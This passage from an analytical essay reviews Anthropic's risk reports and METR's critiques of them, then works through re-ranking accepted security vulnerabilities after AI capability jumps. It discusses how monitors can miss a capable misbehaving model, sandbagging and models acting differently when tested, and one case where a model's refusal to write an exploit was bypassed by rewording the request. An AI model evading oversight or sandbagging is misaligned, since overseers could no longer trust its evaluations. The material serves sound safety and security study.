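A jump in covert capability would therefore weaken evidence that Anthropic had already collected, as well as making future misconduct harder to catch.

Anthropic also argues that if a model did misbehave inside the company, it would probably make several attempts, that many of them would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would notice at least one and act on it. If monitoring has an independent 30 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it will catch at least one of ten attempts 97 per cent of the time. But if a model is skilled enough to succeed on its first attempt, monitoring has only one chance to catch it and will miss it 70 per cent of the time. The case for these safeguards therefore also depends partly on the model's limited capability.

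Anthropic acknowledges several of these problems. It lists as limitations that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" and that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. When the report came out, Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident with Mythos 5, which could contain evidence that undermines the safety case.

### METR's review

METR staff then reviewed the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing.

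Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

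The doubt about detection is arguably more serious than the reliance on limited capability. A safety argument that will eventually fail is still useful if the company can tell when it fails. If the company cannot tell, people may keep citing a low-risk conclusion after the main reason for it no longer holds. The review is also limited, because three people reading one document can judge an argument better than they can judge how well the monitoring works.

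Anthropic commented on the review before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response but did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to closer scrutiny. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

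METR had more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns models that automate research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company can therefore be right that risk is low but wrong about how close its models are to the point where its safety argument fails.

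Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The inability argument had been easier to make a year before. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, citing Opus 4's limited capabilities. By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of research ability had saturated, and its argument that Opus 4.6 could not dangerously automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that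 this evidence did not adequately support the claim.

Safeguards are not automatically a firmer basis for a safety case than limited capability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon also worsened retroactively after the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter).

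### Why failed tests prove little

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Tests therefore give a *lower bound* on capability, the least that the model can do, while an inability argument needs an upper bound, the most that it can do.

In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's capability, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR would have needed to develop harder tasks to find the limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the model's visible mistakes, such as misreading detailed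 instructions, and on earlier trends.

A model that fails a long run of tests can still be dangerous. A model with a 1 per cent chance of building a working chain on each attempt will fail 30 tests in a row about 74 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. An attacker who lets the same model try 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If each attempt costs $50, as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy did, the attacker spends at most $15,000.

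Extra training on the proxy tasks helps, as in Clymer and colleagues' third premise. If people show a model how to do a task and it still fails, it probably can't do the task that way. But it might succeed with a strategy the examples left out.

A model may also behave differently if it knows it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) raised this concern about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, doubting that the assessment was sensitive enough to reveal misalignment. Sandbagging creates the same problem for capability tests.

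### Safety cases that update

Goemans and colleagues included a way to reopen their safety case. The developer attaches a *revision protocol*, a policy for how staff will update the argument when circumstances change, and monitors the use of its model and the wider pattern of attacks. The developer must also show that it can respond if a major risk appears quickly. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so it needs more foresight when it writes the safety case for an open model.

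In December 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed partly automating such updates, in what they called *dynamic safety cases*. They linked claims to *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with set limits, an idea from self-driving car safety. If a measurement passes its limit, software identifies the claims that depend on it, and people revise the argument. The researchers demonstrated the method on a safety case for offensive cyber capabilities.

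How much warning the company gets depends on which indicator it chooses. Counting complete exploits is the obvious choice for the small safety case above, but on ExploitBench that count gave no warning before Mythos Preview. If the company had instead set a limit of ten on flaws that give a model useful access to memory inside the sandbox, it would have reopened the safety case one model sooner, because Opus 4.7 had already passed that limit.

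Anthropic's process was slower than this. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the coverage date of 15 July was already long past when the report appeared. METR's first review came out 97 days after 15 July. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 60 per cent in 97 days.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of each model at release. This would suit a model like Model 2, which Anthropic had not released but staff could use. Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors monitor safety cases continuously and revoke approval when new evidence invalidates them.

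Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying safety cases, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She argues that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing more evidence. Her objection also applies to dynamic safety cases, where a claim can update automatically only if it is precise enough to attach an indicator to. "The model completes none of these 41 exploits" is precise enough and "the risk is low" is not, but claims as narrow as the first may not settle whether the model is safe.

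### What reopens a nuclear safety case

Nuclear regulators reopen safety cases on a schedule and in response to events. British operators review each plant's case about every ten years and must also justify any modification that could affect safety.

New information about a danger can reopen a safety case even if the plant has not changed. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told American operators to reassess their earthquake and flood risks using current methods. A sea wall built to the old flood estimate might be too low for the new one.

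The commission treats attackers in a similar way. It maintains a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a plant's guards and barriers must defeat, so each security plan depends on a written assumption about what attackers can do. It made the described attackers stronger in April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and operators had to revise their plans to match. The commission also stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

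AI developers could copy much of this by reviewing safety cases on fixed dates and whenever somebody changes the model or publishes a relevant test result. But they would have to move faster than American nuclear operators, who had about 18 months to meet the 2003 requirements. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

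## Re-ranking a register of accepted weaknesses

American nuclear operators must revise their security plans when the regulator revises its description of the likely attackers. A security team can likewise reassess the weaknesses it accepted based on a view of attackers that is now outdated.

Three existing schemes supply most of what a re-ranking process needs. The US government's process for deciding whether a system may run allows *ongoing authorisation*, in which a named official repeatedly decides whether to keep accepting the risk. *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide from the government software contractor Rise8, quotes the relevant NIST text, which replaces a fixed end date with a review frequency. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) sets rules for companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from CCDB, the board that develops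 Common Criteria, explains how to reassess a certified product after attackers improve.

None of these schemes covers the whole job, so the procedure below fills the gaps:

| Step | Existing basis | Author's addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record what each acceptance relies on | FedRAMP requires a written reason | The capability assumption, the barrier and an expiry date |
| 2. Name triggers for a review | Rise8's guide covers reviews at set intervals or after events | A trigger matched to each barrier |
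| 3. Select the entries whose assumption has failed | CCDB reopens only the work that new attacks affect | A quick test for entries that capability cannot affect |
| 4. Search them for chains | FedRAMP asks how a flaw interacts with earlier ones | Repeating the search after a capability jump |
| 5. Attempt exploitation in a safe setting | CCDB allows new attack tests on old flaws | Using the strongest model available |
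| 6. Fix, add a hard barrier or accept again | NIST's usual responses to risk | A new expiry date for anything accepted again |

### Recording the assumption

From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP will require cloud providers to label a vulnerability "accepted" if they have not repaired it, or reduced its risk to almost nothing, within 192 days of evaluating it. Providers therefore cannot leave a flaw in a backlog indefinitely without admitting it. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027 but brought the date forward to match CISA's directive. Providers that do not follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

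The record of an accepted vulnerability has to include how and when the provider found it, whether input from the internet can reach it, how much harm it could do and why the provider accepted it. It also has to include whether the provider considers the flaw "likely exploitable". Under the definitions in FedRAMP (2026), that judgment depends on what a "likely threat actor" who knows about the flaw could do, but the definitions do not specify how skilled that actor is. Two providers could therefore judge the same flaw differently without either record showing why.

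A more useful entry might read: "We accepted this flaw because address randomisation stops an attacker with an ordinary account from finding the kernel's address. Reopen this entry if anyone finds a memory leak on this server." Someone who has never seen the flaw could tell from this entry whether the reason for accepting it still holds.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) treats an out-of-date statement about a security control as a vulnerability that the provider must find and correct like any other. A team could apply the same rule to an out-of-date assumption about capabilities.

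### Setting an expiry date

Common Criteria certificates once lasted indefinitely unless withdrawn. Since June 2019 they have had a limited life, partly because attackers' know-how changes. The default life of five years is an administrative compromise. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) says a certificate is technically valid only on the day of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop.

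That is a reasonable objection to any claim that an acceptance will stay safe until a certain date. An expiry date can still be useful as a deadline for reviewing the acceptance, and a rough forecast is enough to set it.

Suppose a team tolerates an exposure of up to 5 per cent. It has accepted a flaw with an impact of 0.8, so the highest likelihood it can tolerate is:

0.05 / 0.8 = 0.0625

The team estimates a 0.5 chance that someone will attempt the attack in a given year. The attack has two links, each with a 0.2 chance of success, so the likelihood of a successful attack that year is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. This likelihood reaches the limit when the chance at each link rises to about 0.35, which is a rise of about 0.8 units on the scale that compares capability with difficulty. If capability rises by one unit every three months, the acceptance should expire after about ten weeks, so an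 annual review would come more than nine months too late.

Some entries need no such date. For a flaw with an impact of 0.02, the same division gives a highest tolerable likelihood of 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5. Because no probability can exceed 1, greater attacker capability alone cannot push this flaw over the limit. An ordinary annual review is enough, as long as the impact estimate is right.

### Choosing triggers

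A jump can arrive before the expiry date, so each entry also needs an event that reopens it. Rise8 describes ongoing authorisation as driven by either time or events, which leaves room for this. The event should match the reason for the acceptance:

| The acceptance relies on | Reopen the entry when |
|---|---|
| A lack of skilled attackers | A model exploits similar flaws without help in a published test |
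| A repair before any attack | The median time to exploit for similar flaws approaches the repair deadline |
| The cost of an attack | A similar exploit costs less than the target is worth |
| A hard barrier | A model gets past that barrier, or the team finds a flaw that defeats it |
| The limits of a model used inside the organisation | Staff propose to install a new model |
| No route to the faulty code | Someone changes the code or the network |

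Matching triggers to barriers keeps the work manageable. If a team reopened every entry for each new model, it would review the whole register several times a year and would probably soon stop doing it properly.

FedRAMP's advice to its customers has no trigger of this kind. It recommends that agencies generally look at an accepted vulnerability only when it is added to the list, or when the agency's own use or authorisation of the service changes. It also suggests that they usually ignore vulnerabilities in the lowest two of its five harm ratings. This saves a lot of reading, but a small memory leak would probably get one of those ratings, so an agency that followed the advice might never look at it.

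### Selecting entries and searching for chains

Once a trigger occurs, the team needs to find the entries that relied on the failed assumption. Common Criteria reassessment is the closest existing model, because the product stays the same and only the attacks change. The evaluators start from their original list of potential vulnerabilities. They may change the attack ratings and run new tests on weaknesses they had left in place as residual vulnerabilities. They also search public sources for new kinds of attack.

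The scheme has an incentive problem because reassessment happens when the certificate holder asks for it. Under the 2021 rules, a product that passes gets an extended certificate if the holder publishes the result. If it fails and the holder keeps the result private, the certificate moves to an archive. A company that expects to fail therefore has good reason to wait until the certificate is about to expire. CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), a Japanese translation of a newer version, shows that the board has since revised the rules. A risk register has the same problem if the person who accepted a weakness is also the only one who can reopen it.

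The next step is to look for chains. FedRAMP tells providers to consider how a vulnerability interacts with ones they detected earlier, especially those they have partly or fully mitigated. A provider would normally do this when it finds a new flaw, but after a capability jump it also needs to compare the old flaws with each other again, even if it has added nothing to the list.

The team should include every entry in this search, not only those it has selected, because a flaw that is harmless alone can still complete a chain. A register of six entries has only 15 pairs, and the team can quickly rule out most of them because the two weaknesses are on unconnected systems.

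### Testing in a safe setting

Cloudflare's trials of Mythos Preview are a practical model for organising the tests. Cloudflare ran about fifty AI agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in a small part of the code. These agents could build and run test programs in temporary directories. A separate agent then tried to disprove each finding and could not report any of its own. For flaws in shared libraries, other agents checked whether input from outside the system could reach the faulty code. Cloudflare considers this check the most important stage.

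A team with a register can skip much of the search because it already knows where its weaknesses are. It needs to build a copy of the affected system, with no real data and no connection to other systems, and ask a model to complete the attack. Someone should first verify that the copy is isolated, because many of the 2026 incidents began with a test network that staff wrongly believed was offline.

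A successful attack shows that the weakness is exploitable under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might succeed on a later attempt or may have declined to try. In one of Cloudflare's trials, Mythos Preview confirmed several serious memory flaws and then refused to write a demonstration exploit, but responded differently when staff reworded the request. The team should read the transcript before recording a failure as evidence that the barrier held.

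### Six entries before and after a jump

The following register is invented. Its owner tolerates exposures of up to 5 per cent and has accepted all six weaknesses:

| Weakness | Impact | Likelihood before | Exposure before | Likelihood after | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak on a shared server, rated alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.40 | 2% |
| Flaw on the same server that lets a user write to kernel memory, behind address randomisation | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.6% | 0.36 | 29% |
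| Crash in code that no outside input reaches | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| AI test network that staff believe is offline, but nobody has checked | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 0.18 | 11% |
| Database logs that staff review once a week | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.3% | 0.18 | 9% |
| Web page defect that anyone can trigger, which only garbles the text | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.8% | 0.90 | 1.8% |

Before the capability jump, the garbled web page ranks first, and the write flaw from the expiry calculation ranks just below it. The write flaw has a 0.5 chance of being attempted. The attacker must then obtain a kernel address and make the write work, and each step has a 0.2 chance of success.

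After the jump, those links rise to 0.8 and 0.9. The leak elsewhere in the register can supply the address, so the likelihood becomes:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

A team that re-rated the write flaw without noticing the leak might have left the first link at 0.2 and calculated an exposure of 7 per cent instead of 29. The leak itself rises only to 2 per cent, because its entry describes the loss of a few fragments of memory. Raising its likelihood to certainty would bring it only to 5 per cent.

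The test network's likelihood combines a 0.2 chance that the network has a route to the internet with the chance that a model inside would find and misuse that route. A more capable model raises the second chance from 0.05 to 0.9.

The log review depended on slow attacks. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance each year that an intruder gets into the database, and each weekly review has a 70 per cent chance of catching an intruder who is still there. An attack that lasts three weeks has to survive three reviews:

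0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.005

An attack that takes one day finishes between reviews six times out of seven. In the remaining case it still has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the one review it meets:

0.2 × (6/7 + 1/7 × 0.3) = 0.18

The crash and the web page keep their ranks. A more skilled attacker still cannot reach the faulty code behind the crash, and the garbled text on the web page is no more harmful when a model causes it. The crash needs to be reviewed again if the code changes, since a code change turned the harmless FFmpeg bug into a vulnerability.

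The team now has three entries over its limit and can compare possible repairs. Fixing the write flaw leaves only the leak, at 2 per cent. If the team fixes the leak instead, an attacker could look for another. With a 0.3 chance of finding one, the write flaw's exposure would still be:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 11%

So the team should fix the write flaw first, even though the leak made it dangerous. If the team cannot repair the flaw yet, it could move the customer data to a server that fewer people can log in to and accept the remaining risk for a few weeks.

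The test network should be checked for a route out before anyone spends money on it, which would take an engineer an afternoon. If there is no route, the exposure is almost zero. If there is one, the exposure is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent until somebody closes it. The 11 per cent in the table is an average of these two cases.

Reviewing the logs daily would cut their exposure to 3 per cent if attacks took a full day. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against the Zero Energy network took just over five hours. At that speed most attacks would finish between daily reviews, and the exposure would be about 8 per cent. The team needs monitoring that can block an attack in progress.

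The team would need to act on the write flaw even if the jump had been smaller. If the flaw's two links had risen only to 0.4 and 0.5, its exposure would be 8 per cent. It would rank below the test network but still be over the limit.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations rate likelihood and impact as low or high and read the level of risk from a coloured grid. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one and, in some circumstances, do worse than choosing at random.

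The trouble is greatest when likely risks tend to be mild and serious ones tend to be unlikely. On a grid that divides both scales at 0.5, a risk is "low" if both ratings are low and "medium" if only one is high. If likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, a risk with likelihood 0.35 and impact 0.4 is "low", with an exposure of 14 per cent, while one with likelihood 0.65 and impact 0.1 is "medium", with an exposure of 6.5 per cent. Every "medium" risk under this condition has a lower exposure than every "low" one.

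Accepted weaknesses probably follow this pattern, because organisations have already repaired most of those that are both likely and harmful. Those that remain are mostly unlikely or mild, so a grid is a particularly poor tool for this kind of register.

It can also hide a jump completely. On the same grid, none of the six entries above would change colour. The write flaw's exposure rises eighteenfold, but its likelihood stays under 0.5, which still counts as low. The grid would still rate the write flaw "medium", the same as the garbled web page.

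A finer grid would show more of the change but would still have boundaries. The numbers in the register are guesses, and 0.36 looks more exact than it is. But the calculation at least shows which guesses went into it, so a colleague who thinks the second link should be 0.5 can enter that value and see how the result changes.

### Errors in automatic re-scoring

A team with thousands of accepted weaknesses may want a language model to re-score them all. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how well models do this. Eight models rated 240 reports, with several styles of prompt. Outside researchers had sent the reports to software makers through Huntr, a platform that pays for such reports, and the researcher and the maker had agreed on a CVSS vector for each one.

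Without extra training, the models assigned the correct severity band to at most 49.58 per cent of reports. Answering "medium" every time would have been correct for 39.17 per cent. Extra training raised one small model's accuracy to 56.25 per cent, but Feng and colleagues consider that figure optimistic because they chose the training settings using the same reports they tested the model on.

The direction of the errors matters more for a risk register. Every model rated at least 45 per cent of the reports too high, whichever prompt it was given. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low. Feng and colleagues suggest this happens because one plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, whereas a low score requires evidence that no such route exists, which a report rarely provides.

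Suppose a team gives such a model 100 accepted weaknesses with low ratings, five of which have become serious. If the model recognises only 4 per cent of the other 95 as low, it will raise the ratings of about 91 by mistake. If it also raises the five serious ones, the team will have about 96 raised entries, only five of them correct, and will be little better off than before.

Most of the models tested were old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so current ones may well do better. The researchers tried a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. It calculated the scores correctly, but in one case it still assumed more than the report claimed. That report described a website that let someone change an account's email address without a password. Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and gave a score of 6.1. When the researchers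 reorganised the report to separate the reporter's claims from what the test had shown, the score fell to 4.2.

The higher score was not obviously wrong. Huntr's published score for the flaw was 8.1 and the NVD's was 3.5. The model had proposed a chain, which is what a team should look for after a capability jump. But the team should not record a suspected chain in the register as though someone had completed it. When a model suggests a chain, the team should test the entry and change its score only after the test.

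Two of the researchers' recommendations are easy to adopt. A model should choose the vector and let an ordinary program calculate the score, since two of the models gave 9.8 for a vector that scores 10. It should also mark a metric as unknown when the information is missing, so that a person can find it. For the crash in the worked register, a program that traces the routes into the code would give better evidence than another opinion about the report.

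### Which number should change

The worked register changes the likelihoods and keeps the impacts fixed, apart from treating the leak and the write flaw as one attack. Other approaches would record the same jump elsewhere:

| Approach | What changes | The write flaw | The weekly log review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep severity fixed (FIRST) | Local adjustments to the CVSS score, and likelihood | Same base score | Has no CVSS score |
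| Rate against a stated attacker (Common Criteria) | The attack potential required | Needs a less capable attacker | Has no rating of its own |
| Replace scores with decisions (SSVC) | Answers about the flaw | May get a shorter deadline | Has no entry, because it has no CVE |
| Score whole paths (Nagaraja and Bahsi) | The difficulty of each step | Scored together with the leak | Appears as a weak defence on a path |

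**Comparability** favours FIRST's design. A base score means the same thing in every organisation, so two companies can discuss a 7.8 without knowing each other's networks, but FIRST wants each organisation to tailor the adjusted scores. In its guide's example, a firewall lowers a flaw's score from a base of 9.3 to 8.7, and adding a system that blocks known attacks lowers it to 7.7. Further protections bring it down to 1.0, and it ends at 0.1 if nobody has reported an exploit.

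Each of those deductions assumes something about attackers' capabilities. If a new exploit appears, removing the last deduction returns the score only to 1.0. The other 8.3 points were deducted for protections that a more capable attacker may get round. FIRST recommends validating the protections before making the deductions but sets no timetable for checking them again. A team that uses adjusted scores should therefore give each large deduction an expiry date too.

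Common Criteria ratings are comparable as long as evaluators assume the same attacker, but they may disagree about whether a powerful model counts as standard equipment. Path scores depend on how each network is built, so they are hardly comparable between organisations.

Stability is another argument for fixed severity. Contracts and regulations refer to CVSS scores, which would be harder to use if a flaw scored 5.5 in March and 7.8 in May. Someone would also have to do the re-scoring, and NIST already cannot keep up with new flaws. Common Criteria deals with change more openly by attaching a date and an assumed attacker to each result, though the result can still go out of date.

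Rating inflation is the main danger for decision-based approaches. FedRAMP now tells providers to assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of a vulnerability unless there is evidence that they cannot. This is a sensible default after a capability jump because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave the flaw alone. But if the answer is "yes" for nearly every flaw, the question no longer helps to choose between them. Under CISA's directive, a "yes" would move the deadline for an unlisted flaw on an internal system from "next major upgrade" to 60 days. A team that has 600 such flaws and can repair 100 a month would fix only a third of them in time.

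FedRAMP's deadlines are less exposed to this because they also depend on harm. For a service in its second-highest certification class, the recommended deadline for a flaw with the second-highest harm rating and no route from the internet falls from 64 days to 8 if the flaw becomes likely exploitable. With the second-lowest harm rating, it falls from 192 days to 128. A change in attackers' ability therefore shortens the deadline by a much larger proportion for flaws that could do serious damage.

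Attack potential has the opposite problem. As models take over the skilled work, basic attackers can exploit more flaws, and the scale can no longer rank those flaws against each other.

**Uncertainty about attackers** affects all four approaches, but path scores most. Errors multiply along a chain, so overestimating the probability of each of four links by a quarter would overstate the chance of the whole attack by a factor of about 2.4. Missing a path would understate the risk. FIRST's deduction for unreported exploits can also mislead, since an attacker may have a private exploit. With the approaches that require a stated attacker or a default answer, someone at least has to state their assumptions.

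In the register, likelihood is usually the right number to change, since exposure depends on it and the organisation controls it. Impact should change when a completed test or a credible chain shows that the original entry understated the harm, as it did for the leak. The team can still use path analysis to find the chains and a decision tree to set the deadlines, without waiting for anyone to revise the published severity score.
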